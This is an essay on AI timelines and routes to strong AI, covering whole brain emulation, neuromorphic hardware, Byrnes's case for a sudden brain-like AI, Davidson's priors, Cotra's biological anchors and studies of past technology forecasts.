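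The kind of obstacle also affects how much warning people would get. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that if computing power were the last obstacle, researchers would emulate larger and larger animals as computers improved, and people could see the progress toward a human brain. If the last obstacle were a gap in neuroscience, fast computers and good scanners would already exist when someone filled it, and researchers might go from emulating simple animals to emulating people quite suddenly.

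### A fly model that behaves

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly's connectome to build a network of more than 125,000 simulated neurons. They used the same simple equations for every neuron, assumed that every synapse has the same strength, and inferred whether each synapse excites or inhibits from the chemical the neuron probably releases. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart. They also used the model to predict which other neurons would trigger feeding, and experiments on live flies mostly confirmed the predictions.

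This is impressive for a model with so little biological detail, and it suggests that for some reflexes the wiring contains most of the information needed to predict the behavior. But the model's neurons don't fire until someone stimulates them, and the model leaves out learning, hormones and most of the chemicals that change a fly's mood or appetite.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up where Shiu works, connected the model to a simulated body and released a video of the virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding. The company presented it as the first whole brain emulation to produce several behaviours. Outside critics objected that much of the behaviour came from existing control software. The brain model's output passed through a small number of neurons that signalled what to do, such as walk forward or turn, and the software worked out how to move the legs.

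The critics have a good case by the standards of the 2008 roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom would count an emulation of an individual animal as successful only if its activity resembled that animal's more than any other's. They proposed training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation remembered the training. Nobody has done this with a fly. The model's internal activity can't be checked in full because nobody has recorded a whole fly brain neuron by neuron.

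Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) combined the connectome with machine learning. They took the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system and trained the unknown connection strengths until the network could detect motion. Its simulated neurons then responded much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies. If this works in larger brains, researchers may not have to measure everything to emulate them, because training could fill some of the gaps. The result would be partly copied and partly learned, so it would be hard to assign to either route.

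### Why the worm's map was not enough

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Forty years later, no one has built a faithful emulation of the worm, which seems to count heavily against the emulation route.

The main reason is that the map shows which neurons connect but not what the connections do. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out in 2008 that researchers lacked detailed electrical measurements, probably because the worm's neurons are so small. Many of these neurons signal through graded changes in voltage instead of pulses, so a standard pulse-based model doesn't fit them. The neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they aren't connected to, which a wiring diagram can't show.

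In 2023, researchers at Princeton used light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded which others responded. The responses differed from what a model based on the wiring predicted, partly because of those drifting chemicals.

Even with a perfect map, researchers might find that several sets of connection strengths fit their observations. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron circuit that sets a rhythm in a lobster's stomach. Many versions with very different strengths produced almost the same rhythm. This partly helps emulation, because the brain evidently tolerates some variation. But two versions that agree under normal conditions may react differently to a drug or a change in temperature, so a model that behaves correctly in one test isn't necessarily a copy.

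The fly model got further than the worm models even though a fly's brain is much larger, so size is not the main difficulty. Software can now often identify the chemical a fly neuron releases from the neuron's appearance in the images, which shows whether its connections excite or inhibit other neurons. Nobody had this information for the worm in 1986. The worm's history is therefore a reason to doubt that a human connectome alone would be enough for emulation, but a weaker reason to doubt that a connectome combined with recordings would be.

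### Chips that compute with pulses

Neuromorphic engineers borrow much less from the brain. In most of their chips, each unit keeps a running total that slowly decays. Incoming pulses add to the total, and when it reaches a threshold, the unit sends out a pulse and resets.

If a unit has a threshold of 1 and loses 10 percent of its total at each step, three pulses of 0.4 on consecutive steps bring the total to 0.4, then 0.76, then 1.084, and the unit fires. If the same three pulses arrive ten steps apart, the total never exceeds 0.6 and the unit does not fire. The timing of pulses therefore carries information, and a unit that receives none does almost no work. The chips also save energy by storing each connection's strength next to the unit that uses it, whereas an ordinary processor uses much of its power moving numbers to and from memory.

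Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, and uses up to 2,600 watts. In August 2025 Zhejiang University announced Darwin Monkey, which has over 2 billion neurons and more than 100 billion synapses, and uses about 2,000 watts. Both systems are still far from matching a brain. Hala Point would need about 7,800 times as many synapses to reach 10¹⁵, and at the same efficiency it would use about 20 megawatts, a million times what a brain uses.

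Neuromorphic chips do best when the input is sparse and the answer has to come quickly on little power. A camera that reports only the pixels that change, for example, gives them little to process when nothing moves. They have also run small language models. In 2025 researchers adapted one with 370 million parameters to Intel's Loihi 2 chip and estimated that it would run up to three times as fast as a comparable transformer on a small graphics processor, using half the energy.

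Neuromorphic chips are much worse at training large networks. A pulse either happens or doesn't, so a tiny change in a connection's strength usually changes nothing, and the training algorithm has no indication of which way to adjust it. Engineers get round this by treating the threshold as a smooth slope during training. That works, but it takes extra effort, and the calculations suit graphics processors better. Transformers also consist mostly of dense matrix multiplication, which keeps nearly every unit busy and leaves little idle time to exploit. No company is known to have trained a leading model of 2026 on neuromorphic chips.

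Pulses may not be the most useful feature of the brain to copy. IBM's NorthPole chip keeps its memory close to its processing units, as the brain does, but sends ordinary numbers rather than pulses. In 2024 IBM reported that 16 of these chips ran a language model with 3 billion parameters about 47 times faster than the most energy-efficient graphics processor it tested. SpikingBrain, a Chinese language model from 2025, by contrast uses pulse-like signals, but its developers built it from an existing transformer and trained it on graphics processors.

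Neuromorphic hardware could make strong AI cheaper to run, but it would be a separate route only if some learning method worked well on these chips and badly on other hardware. Nobody has yet shown such a method at scale.

### Eliasmith's forecast

In *On the Eve of Artificial Minds* (2015), the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith predicted that artificial minds would soon become significantly more capable, and proposed a timeline for the next fifty years. He cited rapid growth in funding, robotics, brain-like computing and theories of how whole brains work. His own group had built Spaun, a model of 2.5 million spiking neurons that could do eight tasks, such as recognising a handwritten digit and copying it with a simulated arm.

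Eliasmith was right that machines would improve quickly. Their abilities soon increased enormously, and the money came in larger amounts than almost anyone expected in 2015. But he was largely wrong about what would make them improve, since the gains came mainly from transformers on graphics processors, while models like Spaun remained a tool for neuroscience. An investor who bought shares in a maker of neuromorphic chips on the strength of his forecast would probably have done badly during the biggest boom in the history of AI. His timeline runs to about 2065, so the later part can't be judged yet.

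### Learning from the brain without copying it

If engineers can use the brain's learning method without copying the rest of the brain, they will probably do so before anyone emulates a person. Emulation requires accurate models of neurons and of how synapses change with experience. Once those models exist, other people can drop the details that don't help and train the result from scratch, without scanning anybody. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that partial success at emulation could help AI in this way, for instance if someone could efficiently simulate the circuits and learning rules of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) also lists reverse-engineering evolution's solutions to hard computational problems among the uses of brain models.

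The amounts of information involved suggest that the brain-like route might be much easier than emulation. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, which fit into less than 800 megabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a pulse-level emulation needs 8,000 terabytes, about ten million times as much. Most of an adult brain's detail must therefore come from development and experience, and a learning machine could acquire its own. The comparison somewhat overstates the brain-like route's advantage, because a genome works only in a living cell, which contributes structure not counted in the 800 megabytes.

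Ideas from the brain have helped AI before. The networks that transformed computer vision descend from a 1980 design by Kunihiko Fukushima, who based it on experiments on the visual cortex of cats. Eliasmith had a less visible success in 2019, when he and two colleagues published a memory for neural networks that grew out of their work on how the brain represents time. Researchers led by Albert Gu at Stanford generalised it, which led to S4 and Mamba, the designs that compete with the transformer's attention. In both cases engineers took one idea from the brain and did the rest with ordinary mathematics and a lot of trial and error.

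Emulation could still come first if scanning became very cheap while the brain's learning method remained unknown, because emulators can copy the brain's parts without knowing why evolution arranged them that way. This looks unlikely, since correcting the errors in a map of a human brain would currently cost trillions of dollars. Strong AI might also come first by an unrelated route, then do the neuroscience needed to produce emulations.

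### Byrnes on a sudden brain-like AI

The most radical version of the brain-like route comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. He expects someone to find it, and expects the resulting system to go from obscurity to superintelligence within two years.

Byrnes cites the human cortex as evidence that such a core exists. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, built from about 100 million repeating units, that starts out random and learns nearly everything. It has to be fairly simple, since its instructions fit into the genome. Evolution also changed little between chimpanzees and people, yet people could invent farming, computers and rockets without any modification to the brain's design. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how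 the cortex works, but none yields a useful program. Byrnes concludes that there is a powerful learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet.

He also expects it to need very little computation, and guesses that one gaming graphics processor could train the system and run it at human level and speed. Training would take about a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations that year, so Byrnes's figure would be about 2.5 × 10²¹. A processor that does 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 290 days for this, and twenty of them could do it in about two weeks. His guess about the processing speed needed is close to Moravec's estimate from the retina, and anyone who thinks the brain's chemistry does essential computing will find both too low.

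Byrnes expects the change to be sudden because of how he thinks the system would learn. Language models become useful early because they imitate human text, but this also limits them. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess, and would look worse than a language model for a long time. Byrnes argues that by the time it could do anything a language model couldn't, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. Reaching superintelligence might then take between zero and 30 person-years of further work, and might even happen within a single training run. If the developers got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would make sense once they knew the main idea.

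The argument depends on four things all being true: there is a simple core, people can find it, it takes little compute to run, and partial versions of it are unimpressive. Unlike many other forecasts of sudden progress, it doesn't rely on AI systems that improve themselves. Byrnes says he could be wrong about language models, and his rough guess is that strong AI is 5 to 25 years away.

### Replies to Byrnes

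In the LessWrong discussion of *Foom and Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said he thinks people would see weaker versions first, because even a simple idea can take years to get right. He points out that one could explain the core of a modern language model in about 30 pages, but researchers needed many years to reach it. He also expects developers to combine an early brain-like method with language models and imitation of human data, which would bring useful results sooner and make progress more gradual.

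Who could build the first working version depends largely on how efficient it is. Another estimate in the discussion puts the computation of a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have cost about $200,000 in 2025. If the first brain-like system were a thousand times less efficient than a person, its training would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, about as much as the largest training runs of that year. Only a few companies could afford that, and they would probably have an expensive, visible machine well before anyone could build one on a gaming processor. If the first version were already as efficient as Byrnes expects, his small group could build it without a large company's computing resources, and a large company could immediately give the same method thousands of times more computation.

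Another argument for expecting gradual progress is that evolution works by small changes, so each component of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. If there are twenty components, engineers might find five, build a mediocre system, and then spend years looking for the rest. But engineers don't have to find the components in the order in which they evolved. Someone who copies a steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in, even though steam engines were developed step by step. Byrnes himself answers that a system with some of the components missing would do less than a language model, so nobody would notice it.

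The history of chess and Go programs supports Byrnes's critics more than he allows. AlphaZero learned very quickly, but earlier programs had taken years to progress from the level of weak human players to that of experts. Earlier Go programs that used human games and rules of thumb were already fairly strong. Byrnes accepts the comparison and likens language models to those earlier programs. But if that comparison holds, language models would do a large share of human work before the new design arrived, and the world would by then be very different from today's.

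Others doubt the premise about the cortex. One commenter, who has modelled deeper regions of the brain, suspects that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, which is to build a general predictive model of the world. If so, language models lack something that the deeper regions provide, and strong AI might be a language model with that added. Another commenter points out that several rivals to the transformer, including Mamba, have matched it without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because these rivals all learn from the same text by the same kind of training, and Byrnes expects the missing method to differ in that respect.

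Neuroscience is also an old field that has not found the algorithm, and one commenter saw no compelling reason to expect it in the next five or ten years. Byrnes compares the search to an unsolved problem in mathematics, where a short proof can take a century to find. The comparison is fair, but it gives no reason to expect success soon. Cheaper computation does give some reason, because researchers can now run many experiments at the scale of a human lifetime of learning, which they could not do twenty years ago.

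Later evidence has somewhat weakened his view of language models. He put them in the same category as programming libraries and search engines, helpful to researchers but never researchers themselves. In the summer of 2025, a commenter who works with mathematics said that OpenAI's o3 nearly always gave a wrong proof when asked for a non-trivial one. Since then, AI systems have written manuscripts with computer-checked proofs, which are hard to reconcile with his comparison to search engines. They don't refute his main claim, which concerns much longer projects. He predicted that no language model, however much developers add to it, will ever found a company and take it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

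It would be clear if that prediction failed, but the one about a brain-like AI is much harder to test. Byrnes expects the new design to look like a toy until a year or two before superintelligence, and perhaps until the same week, so a decade without any sign of it would count only slightly against him. The best early evidence would be a small brain-like system that learned a language from about as much experience as a child gets, or an unfamiliar job from about as much as a trainee gets. If such systems appeared and then improved slowly over several years, Greenblatt would have been right about the pace even if Byrnes was right about the design.

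## The case that arrival can be estimated without knowing the route

Forecasters may be able to estimate how likely strong AI is to arrive by a given date without knowing which route will lead to it, just as an insurer can price fire cover without knowing which house will burn. They have tried to do this by adding up the chances of the separate routes, by treating decades of failure as evidence of how hard the problem is, and by estimating how much computation the first strong AI would need whatever its design.

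### Adding up the routes

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that having several paths to superhuman intelligence should make us more confident that somebody will eventually reach it, because if one path fails, another may succeed. Suppose that over some period brain emulation has a 5 percent chance of producing strong AI, a new learning design 10 percent and scaled-up learning 20 percent. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 31.6 percent.

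The routes are not independent, because they all need advanced chips, money and political permission. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of an obstacle that would stop all three, such as a war that halts chip production. If the forecaster allowed for it in her original estimates, the routes must have chances of 10, 20 and 40 percent when the obstacle is absent. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 56.8 percent, and halving this gives 28.4 percent overall, slightly less than the earlier 31.6 percent. But if she forgot the obstacle, she has to halve the 31.6 percent instead, which leaves 15.8 percent, less than she gave to scaling alone.

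The total also depends on how finely she divides the list. If ten designs each had an independent 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 40 percent, but if most of them are variants of the transformer, they will tend to succeed or fail together. Bostrom's argument supports his modest conclusion that an extra route makes arrival somewhat more likely, but it doesn't help her with the harder task of estimating the 5, 10 and 20 percent.

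### Counting the years of failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, which funds work on the risks of AI, Davidson (2021) tried to estimate the chance of strong AI by 2036 without relying on estimates for particular routes. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and asked what chance that person should give if they had since heard only how much effort the field had made and that it had not yet built strong AI.

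One traditional answer is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next attempt succeeds after n failures and no successes. By 2020 research had failed for 64 years, so the rule gave a 1 in 66 chance of success in the following year and about a 20 percent chance by 2036. Davidson rejected the rule because it would have given a 50 percent chance of strong AI in the first year of research and 91 percent within ten years. Counting each month as an attempt, instead of each year, would raise the ten-year figure to 99 percent, although the problem itself is the same.

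In his alternative, the forecaster chooses the chance of success in the first year, f. The annual chance is constant but unknown, and each failure makes a low value more likely. In the version Davidson preferred, the chance for the next year after n failures is 1/(1/f + n). If f is 1/300, then after 70 years of failure it is 1 in 370. The chance of failing next year is therefore 369/370, the year after that 370/371, and so on. When we multiply ten of these fractions together, everything cancels except 369/379, so the chance of success within ten years is 10/379, or 2.6 percent. In general, the chance of success within k more years is:

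k / (1/f − 1 + n + k)

With f at 1/100 the ten-year chance is 5.6 percent, and with f at 1/1,000 it is 0.9 percent.

Seventy years of failure lower the annual chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, because someone who thought strong AI had an even chance of taking more than three centuries would hardly be surprised by seventy years without it. A person who uses this method and still thinks strong AI is very unlikely in the next ten years must have thought from the start that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

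The answer therefore depends mostly on f, which Davidson estimated from several kinds of past achievement. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, in a median of 75 years. Because that list leaves out failures, he adjusted for them and took 1/300 as a cautious estimate. Mathematicians solve about 1 in 170 notable open conjectures each year, but he doubted that a conjecture is much like AGI. He also reasoned that inventions that transform work and society are rare, perhaps two in all of history, so the chance of AGI should be below 1 in 130. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value, and called all of these arguments fairly weak.

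One reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a post explaining the method, called the method useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" at AGI. Davidson partly answers this objection. He chose f by asking how likely success is over decades, so counting each month as a trial instead of each year lowers the chance per trial and leaves the forecast almost unchanged. He also tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. These give almost no chance of success in the early years, but after about 50 years their estimates are within a factor of two of the simple formula's. A person in isolation doesn't know how many steps remain, and as far as she knows, there could be only one.

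### Counting effort instead of years

AI researchers did far more work in 2025 than in 1965, so it seems odd to count the two years equally. Davidson's other versions count each 1 percent increase in total researcher-years spent on AI, or in the computation used to train the largest model.

To compare these with calendar years, he defined an ordinary year of research as one with 4.3 percent growth, roughly the average yearly growth in the number of researchers in the United States between 1930 and 2014. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11 percent a year. That is about 2.5 times as many 1 percent steps each year (ln 1.11 ÷ ln 1.043), so one year of AI research counts as 2.5 ordinary years.

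Davidson guessed that about five doublings of training compute matter as much as one doubling of total research effort. He based this on image recognition, where better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed result 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half doublings, while research effort roughly doubled. On this guess, one doubling of training compute counts as about 3.3 ordinary years. The largest training run of 2025 used about 69 doublings more compute than a dollar would have bought in 1956, his starting point. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, as it has recently, it would double 20 more times in the next ten years.

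With f at 1/300, these assumptions give the following chances for the ten years from 2026:

| What counts as effort | Ordinary years so far | Ordinary years in the next ten | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 70 | 10 | 2.6% |
| Researcher-years | 174 | 25 | 5.0% |
| Training compute | 226 | 66 | 11% |

The same 1-in-300 starting point gives a chance four times as high when we count computation, because so much of the growth in computation falls in the next decade. Davidson found a similar pattern in 2021. His central estimates for 2036 were 4 percent when counting calendar years, 8 percent when counting researcher-years and 15 percent when counting computation. His overall estimate was 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

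Once the calculation uses training compute, it is no longer independent of the route. Davidson acknowledged that it relies on the hypothesis that larger training runs drive progress toward AGI. Someone who expects strong AI to come from brain emulation, where the main cost is the labour of correcting scans, has little reason to count doublings of training compute.

The method also deliberately ignores how capable present systems are. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term estimates too high, since the best systems were obviously a long way from AGI. In 2026 the capabilities of current systems suggest that the estimates are too low. Someone who had arrived at 2.6 percent without knowing about these systems would probably raise it after using one for an afternoon.

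### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, estimated the required computation directly in a 2020 report forecasting "transformative AI", or AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most readers treated this as close to AGI.

Cotra started from an estimate of how much computation a human brain does, then asked how much it would take to train a comparable machine. She considered several possibilities, which she called biological anchors. Training might take only as much computation as a brain performs while a child grows up, which Davidson puts at about 10²⁴ operations. It might instead take the amount needed to train a neural network roughly as powerful as a brain, which depends on whether the network gets useful feedback within seconds or only after years. At the high end, it might take as much computation as all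 the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed, about 10⁴¹ operations.

She gave each anchor a weight and combined them into one probability distribution. She then lowered the computing requirement year by year to allow for better algorithms, and forecast the largest training run anyone would pay for as chips became cheaper and budgets grew. The chance of transformative AI by a given year was the share of the distribution that fell within what developers could afford by then. According to the blogger Scott Alexander in *Biological Anchors* (2022), she estimated a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

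In 2022, Cotra moved her median estimate to 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander traces most of the original error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had forecast spending and chip prices fairly well, but she expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and the measured figure was about 200 percent. Her main source was a single study of image recognition, and she lowered its rate because she thought progress on a broad task would be slower. She acknowledged that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

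A mistake in a growth rate compounds. Effective compute is the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Alexander reports that Cotra's inputs implied growth of about 3.6-fold a year, while the research group Epoch AI measured 10.7-fold, close to the tenfold that Genewein and colleagues estimate. Covering the seventeen powers of ten between her smallest and largest anchors takes about 31 years at 3.6-fold, but less than 17 at 10.7-fold. John Crox reviewed a later version of the model, by Davidson, and when he put in Epoch's numbers, the forecast for AGI moved to 2030.

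Alexander counts this largely in favour of the method, since correcting one or two inputs makes it agree with current opinion. But current opinion could be wrong, and many people hold it because they have looked at the same trends in computation. Sarma and colleagues note that the influential compute-based models still lack independent validation. The anchor that requires the least computation has also been partly tested. Training runs passed 10²⁴ operations in 2022 and reached about 300 times that by 2025, but none has produced strong AI.

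Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had noticed another weakness by 2022. Cotra used a single number for the rate of algorithmic progress when she should have used a range. As a result, her model gave less than a 10 percent chance of arrival as early as today's median forecast.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky thought that better numbers could not fix the method. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he pointed out that nobody would predict that strong AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing the amounts seems reasonable only because we know so little about how the brain or a future AI uses computation.

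Yudkowsky's historical example was Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs ten trillion operations a second. Moravec predicted strong AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed. One reached it in 2008, so his hardware forecast was excellent, but it was almost no help in predicting AI. Cotra could reply that Moravec counted the computation needed to run a mind but not to train it. Yudkowsky expected this reply, and said that each new forecaster corrects the previous one's choice of biological quantity and then makes the same kind of comparison.

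In his view, the date depends on how much computation is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computation a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters have a graph only for available computation. Knowledge mostly increases, so he expected estimates of the required computation to be too high if they were based on today's methods. He thought that by 2040 developers would have found a different method and would be using it instead of a faster version of the training that Cotra described.

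Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that the report was better read as setting bounds on the date than as pinpointing it. If evolution needed a certain amount of computation to produce intelligence, human engineers probably won't need more, whatever design they choose. He added that the anchors give people who expect strong AI soon for other reasons no reason to change their minds. Yudkowsky's main criticism is much weaker on this reading, because a design that needs less computation would only bring the date forward.

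A bound still has to be low enough to be useful. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year from their 2025 level, they would take about 24 years to reach 10⁴¹ operations. If better algorithms also reduced the requirement threefold a year, training runs would meet it in 13 or 14 years. Neither date is a realistic forecast, because spending could not grow at the necessary rate for that long, but the difference between them shows how much even a bound depends on algorithms continuing to improve. The childhood anchor, which would give a much earlier date, has already failed as an upper bound because training runs have gone far beyond it without producing strong AI.

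Events so far support parts of both positions. Cotra's estimated date looks too late, as Yudkowsky predicted. But Alexander notes that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared, and that most progress since 2020 has come from more computation and better use of it, the quantities Cotra tried to measure.

### Where algorithmic progress comes from

All three methods assume that progress is fairly regular, even though nobody can predict the individual ideas behind it. Davidson gives each unit of effort the same unknown chance of success, and Cotra extends a rate of improvement into the future. Anyone who assigns a 10 percent chance to a new learning design also assumes that such designs appear at a roughly knowable rate.

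This assumption is safer when progress consists of many small improvements. Suppose improvements arrive at random, at an average of 100 a decade. The number in any one decade will typically be within about 10 of that average, or 10 percent. If the same progress came from an average of four large improvements a decade, the typical variation would be two, or 50 percent, and there would be a 14 percent chance (e⁻²) of going five years without any.

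Researchers disagree about whether AI advances mainly through steady progress or through a few major inventions. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) fits a statistical model to published results from 103 transformers and 127 other language models. It estimates that better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about 20,000 in nine years. The transformer accounted for a factor of seven, which on a logarithmic scale is about 20 percent of the total (ln 7 ÷ ln 20,000), or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The paper finds no clear slowdown after the transformer appeared. If these estimates are right, the most famous invention in the field was only a modest part of a steady trend.

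Gundlach and colleagues challenged this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed later improvements from small models to measure how much each had contributed, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. To test whether some improvements are worth more in larger models, they then trained three kinds of network at several sizes, which were a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer without the changes made since 2017, and an LSTM (the leading kind of language network before the transformer). The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computation, while most of the later changes gave about the same advantage at every size. When they extrapolated to the largest models, the switch to the transformer explained most of the total gain.

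The two results conflict less than they seem to. If a new design is five times as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁸ operations, and its advantage triples with every hundredfold increase in computation, it is 135 times as efficient at 10²⁴ operations (5 × 3³). Ho and colleagues used a single multiplier for the transformer's efficiency advantage at every model size. Because models were growing over time, their method could have attributed much of the transformer's increasing advantage to general progress. Gundlach and colleagues' method has a different weakness, because they measured small models and had to extrapolate a long way to the largest.

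The experiments also bear on Yudkowsky's dispute with Cotra. He had argued that her rate of algorithmic progress implausibly implied that a network built with pre-2017 techniques could match GPT-2 with only about twice the computation. Even Ho and colleagues' estimate of the saving from the transformer alone is about sevenfold. This counts against the rate Cotra chose, though she could have kept her method and used a higher rate.

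If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a smooth curve of improving efficiency can come largely from one big idea whose benefits grow gradually as developers build larger models. We could then learn little from the past decade about how often such ideas arrive, because it contains so few of them. A shortage of chips or money would also slow growth in both computation and efficiency, so forecasts of effective compute would be wrong to treat the two as separate sources of progress, as they usually do.

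## How accurate past forecasts of technology and AI have been

For decades, people have forecast technologies by extending trends, and some now use the same method to estimate when strong AI will arrive. Researchers have checked well over a thousand of the older forecasts and report success rates from 14 to 76 percent. Much of that range comes from differences in how the studies define success.

### Four studies and their scoring rules

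In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had eight experts rate the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). They judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communication. They gave some of their best marks to the wide use of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and their worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap defences against ballistic missiles.

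The scoring was fairly strict. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), experts rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that seemed absurd, and a forecast passed if its average was 2 or lower. A forecast that six experts rated 2 and the other two rated 3, meaning "not yet", would average 2.25 and fail. About 45 forecasts passed.

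Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true, because they gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even bets, give or take a factor of five. At the top of that range, the odds are five to one, or a probability of 83 percent, so they must have thought everything on the main list was even more likely.

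In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) checked about 300 forecasts. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's time horizon before or after the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000, for example, succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 38 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer ones did, which the researchers judged worse than guessing. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when.

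The same group then enlarged the sample. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the group extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, found 2,092 specific enough to assess, and could verify 1,055. Short-term forecasts and those based on numerical trends again did best, but the group could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed.

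*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the 30 percent rule to 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, about population, the economy and energy as well as technology. Of these, 152 succeeded, or 35 percent, and the rate for technology alone was 37 percent. Forecasts more than 20 years ahead did no worse than ten-year ones. The rule allows a wider margin for distant forecasts, with a six-year window for a ten-year forecast and an 18-year window for a 30-year one. That can't be the whole explanation, because Fye and colleagues used the same rule and found that accuracy fell steeply for more distant forecasts.

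Kott and Perconti (2018) reported a much more favorable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists whether each technology now existed. The scientists could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. Forecasts about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

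| Study | Forecasts checked | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | experts' average rating of 2 or better | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | about 300 | event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | event within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | technology exists by 2020, with partial credit | 76% on average |

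Suppose that in 1996 someone predicted a new sensor for 2020, and a company started selling it in 1999. Kott and Perconti's rule counts the forecast as a complete success because the sensor existed by 2020. The forecast fails under the 30 percent rule, which requires a sensor predicted 24 years ahead to appear within about seven years of 2020. Kott and Perconti measured whether forecasters could tell what was feasible, and Fye and colleagues found that experts were good at this.

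All four studies began with things that forecasters had predicted, so none of them counts important technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their work. This limitation matters even more for strong AI, because a learning design that nobody has invented could not appear on any list of predictions.

### Why the scores are hard to use

Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study while looking into long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy, and concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) that such exercises teach very little. Many old forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which might describe a chess computer or nothing that existed in 2000. The records needed to check precise forecasts are also often missing. Mullins could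 verify only 57 percent of the forecasts that were clear enough to assess.

Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50 percent confidence, but not for someone who claimed 90. We usually don't know how hard the questions were either. A forecaster can get a high score by predicting that the world's population will keep growing, and few studies compare forecasters' results with those of a simple method.

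To compare forecasts with chance, Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21 percent of the time. The estimate assumes that the predicted event happens within a 59-year period and is equally likely in each year. The average forecast window in the model is roughly 12 years, or about a fifth of that period. But many predicted events never happen, and Muehlhauser finds this kind of baseline unconvincing. Mullins also concluded that every forecasting method beat guessing, although forecasts from expert opinion succeeded only 17 percent of the time in the sample used for that test. The test could show that a method was worse than guessing, and when it didn't, Mullins took this as evidence that the method was better.

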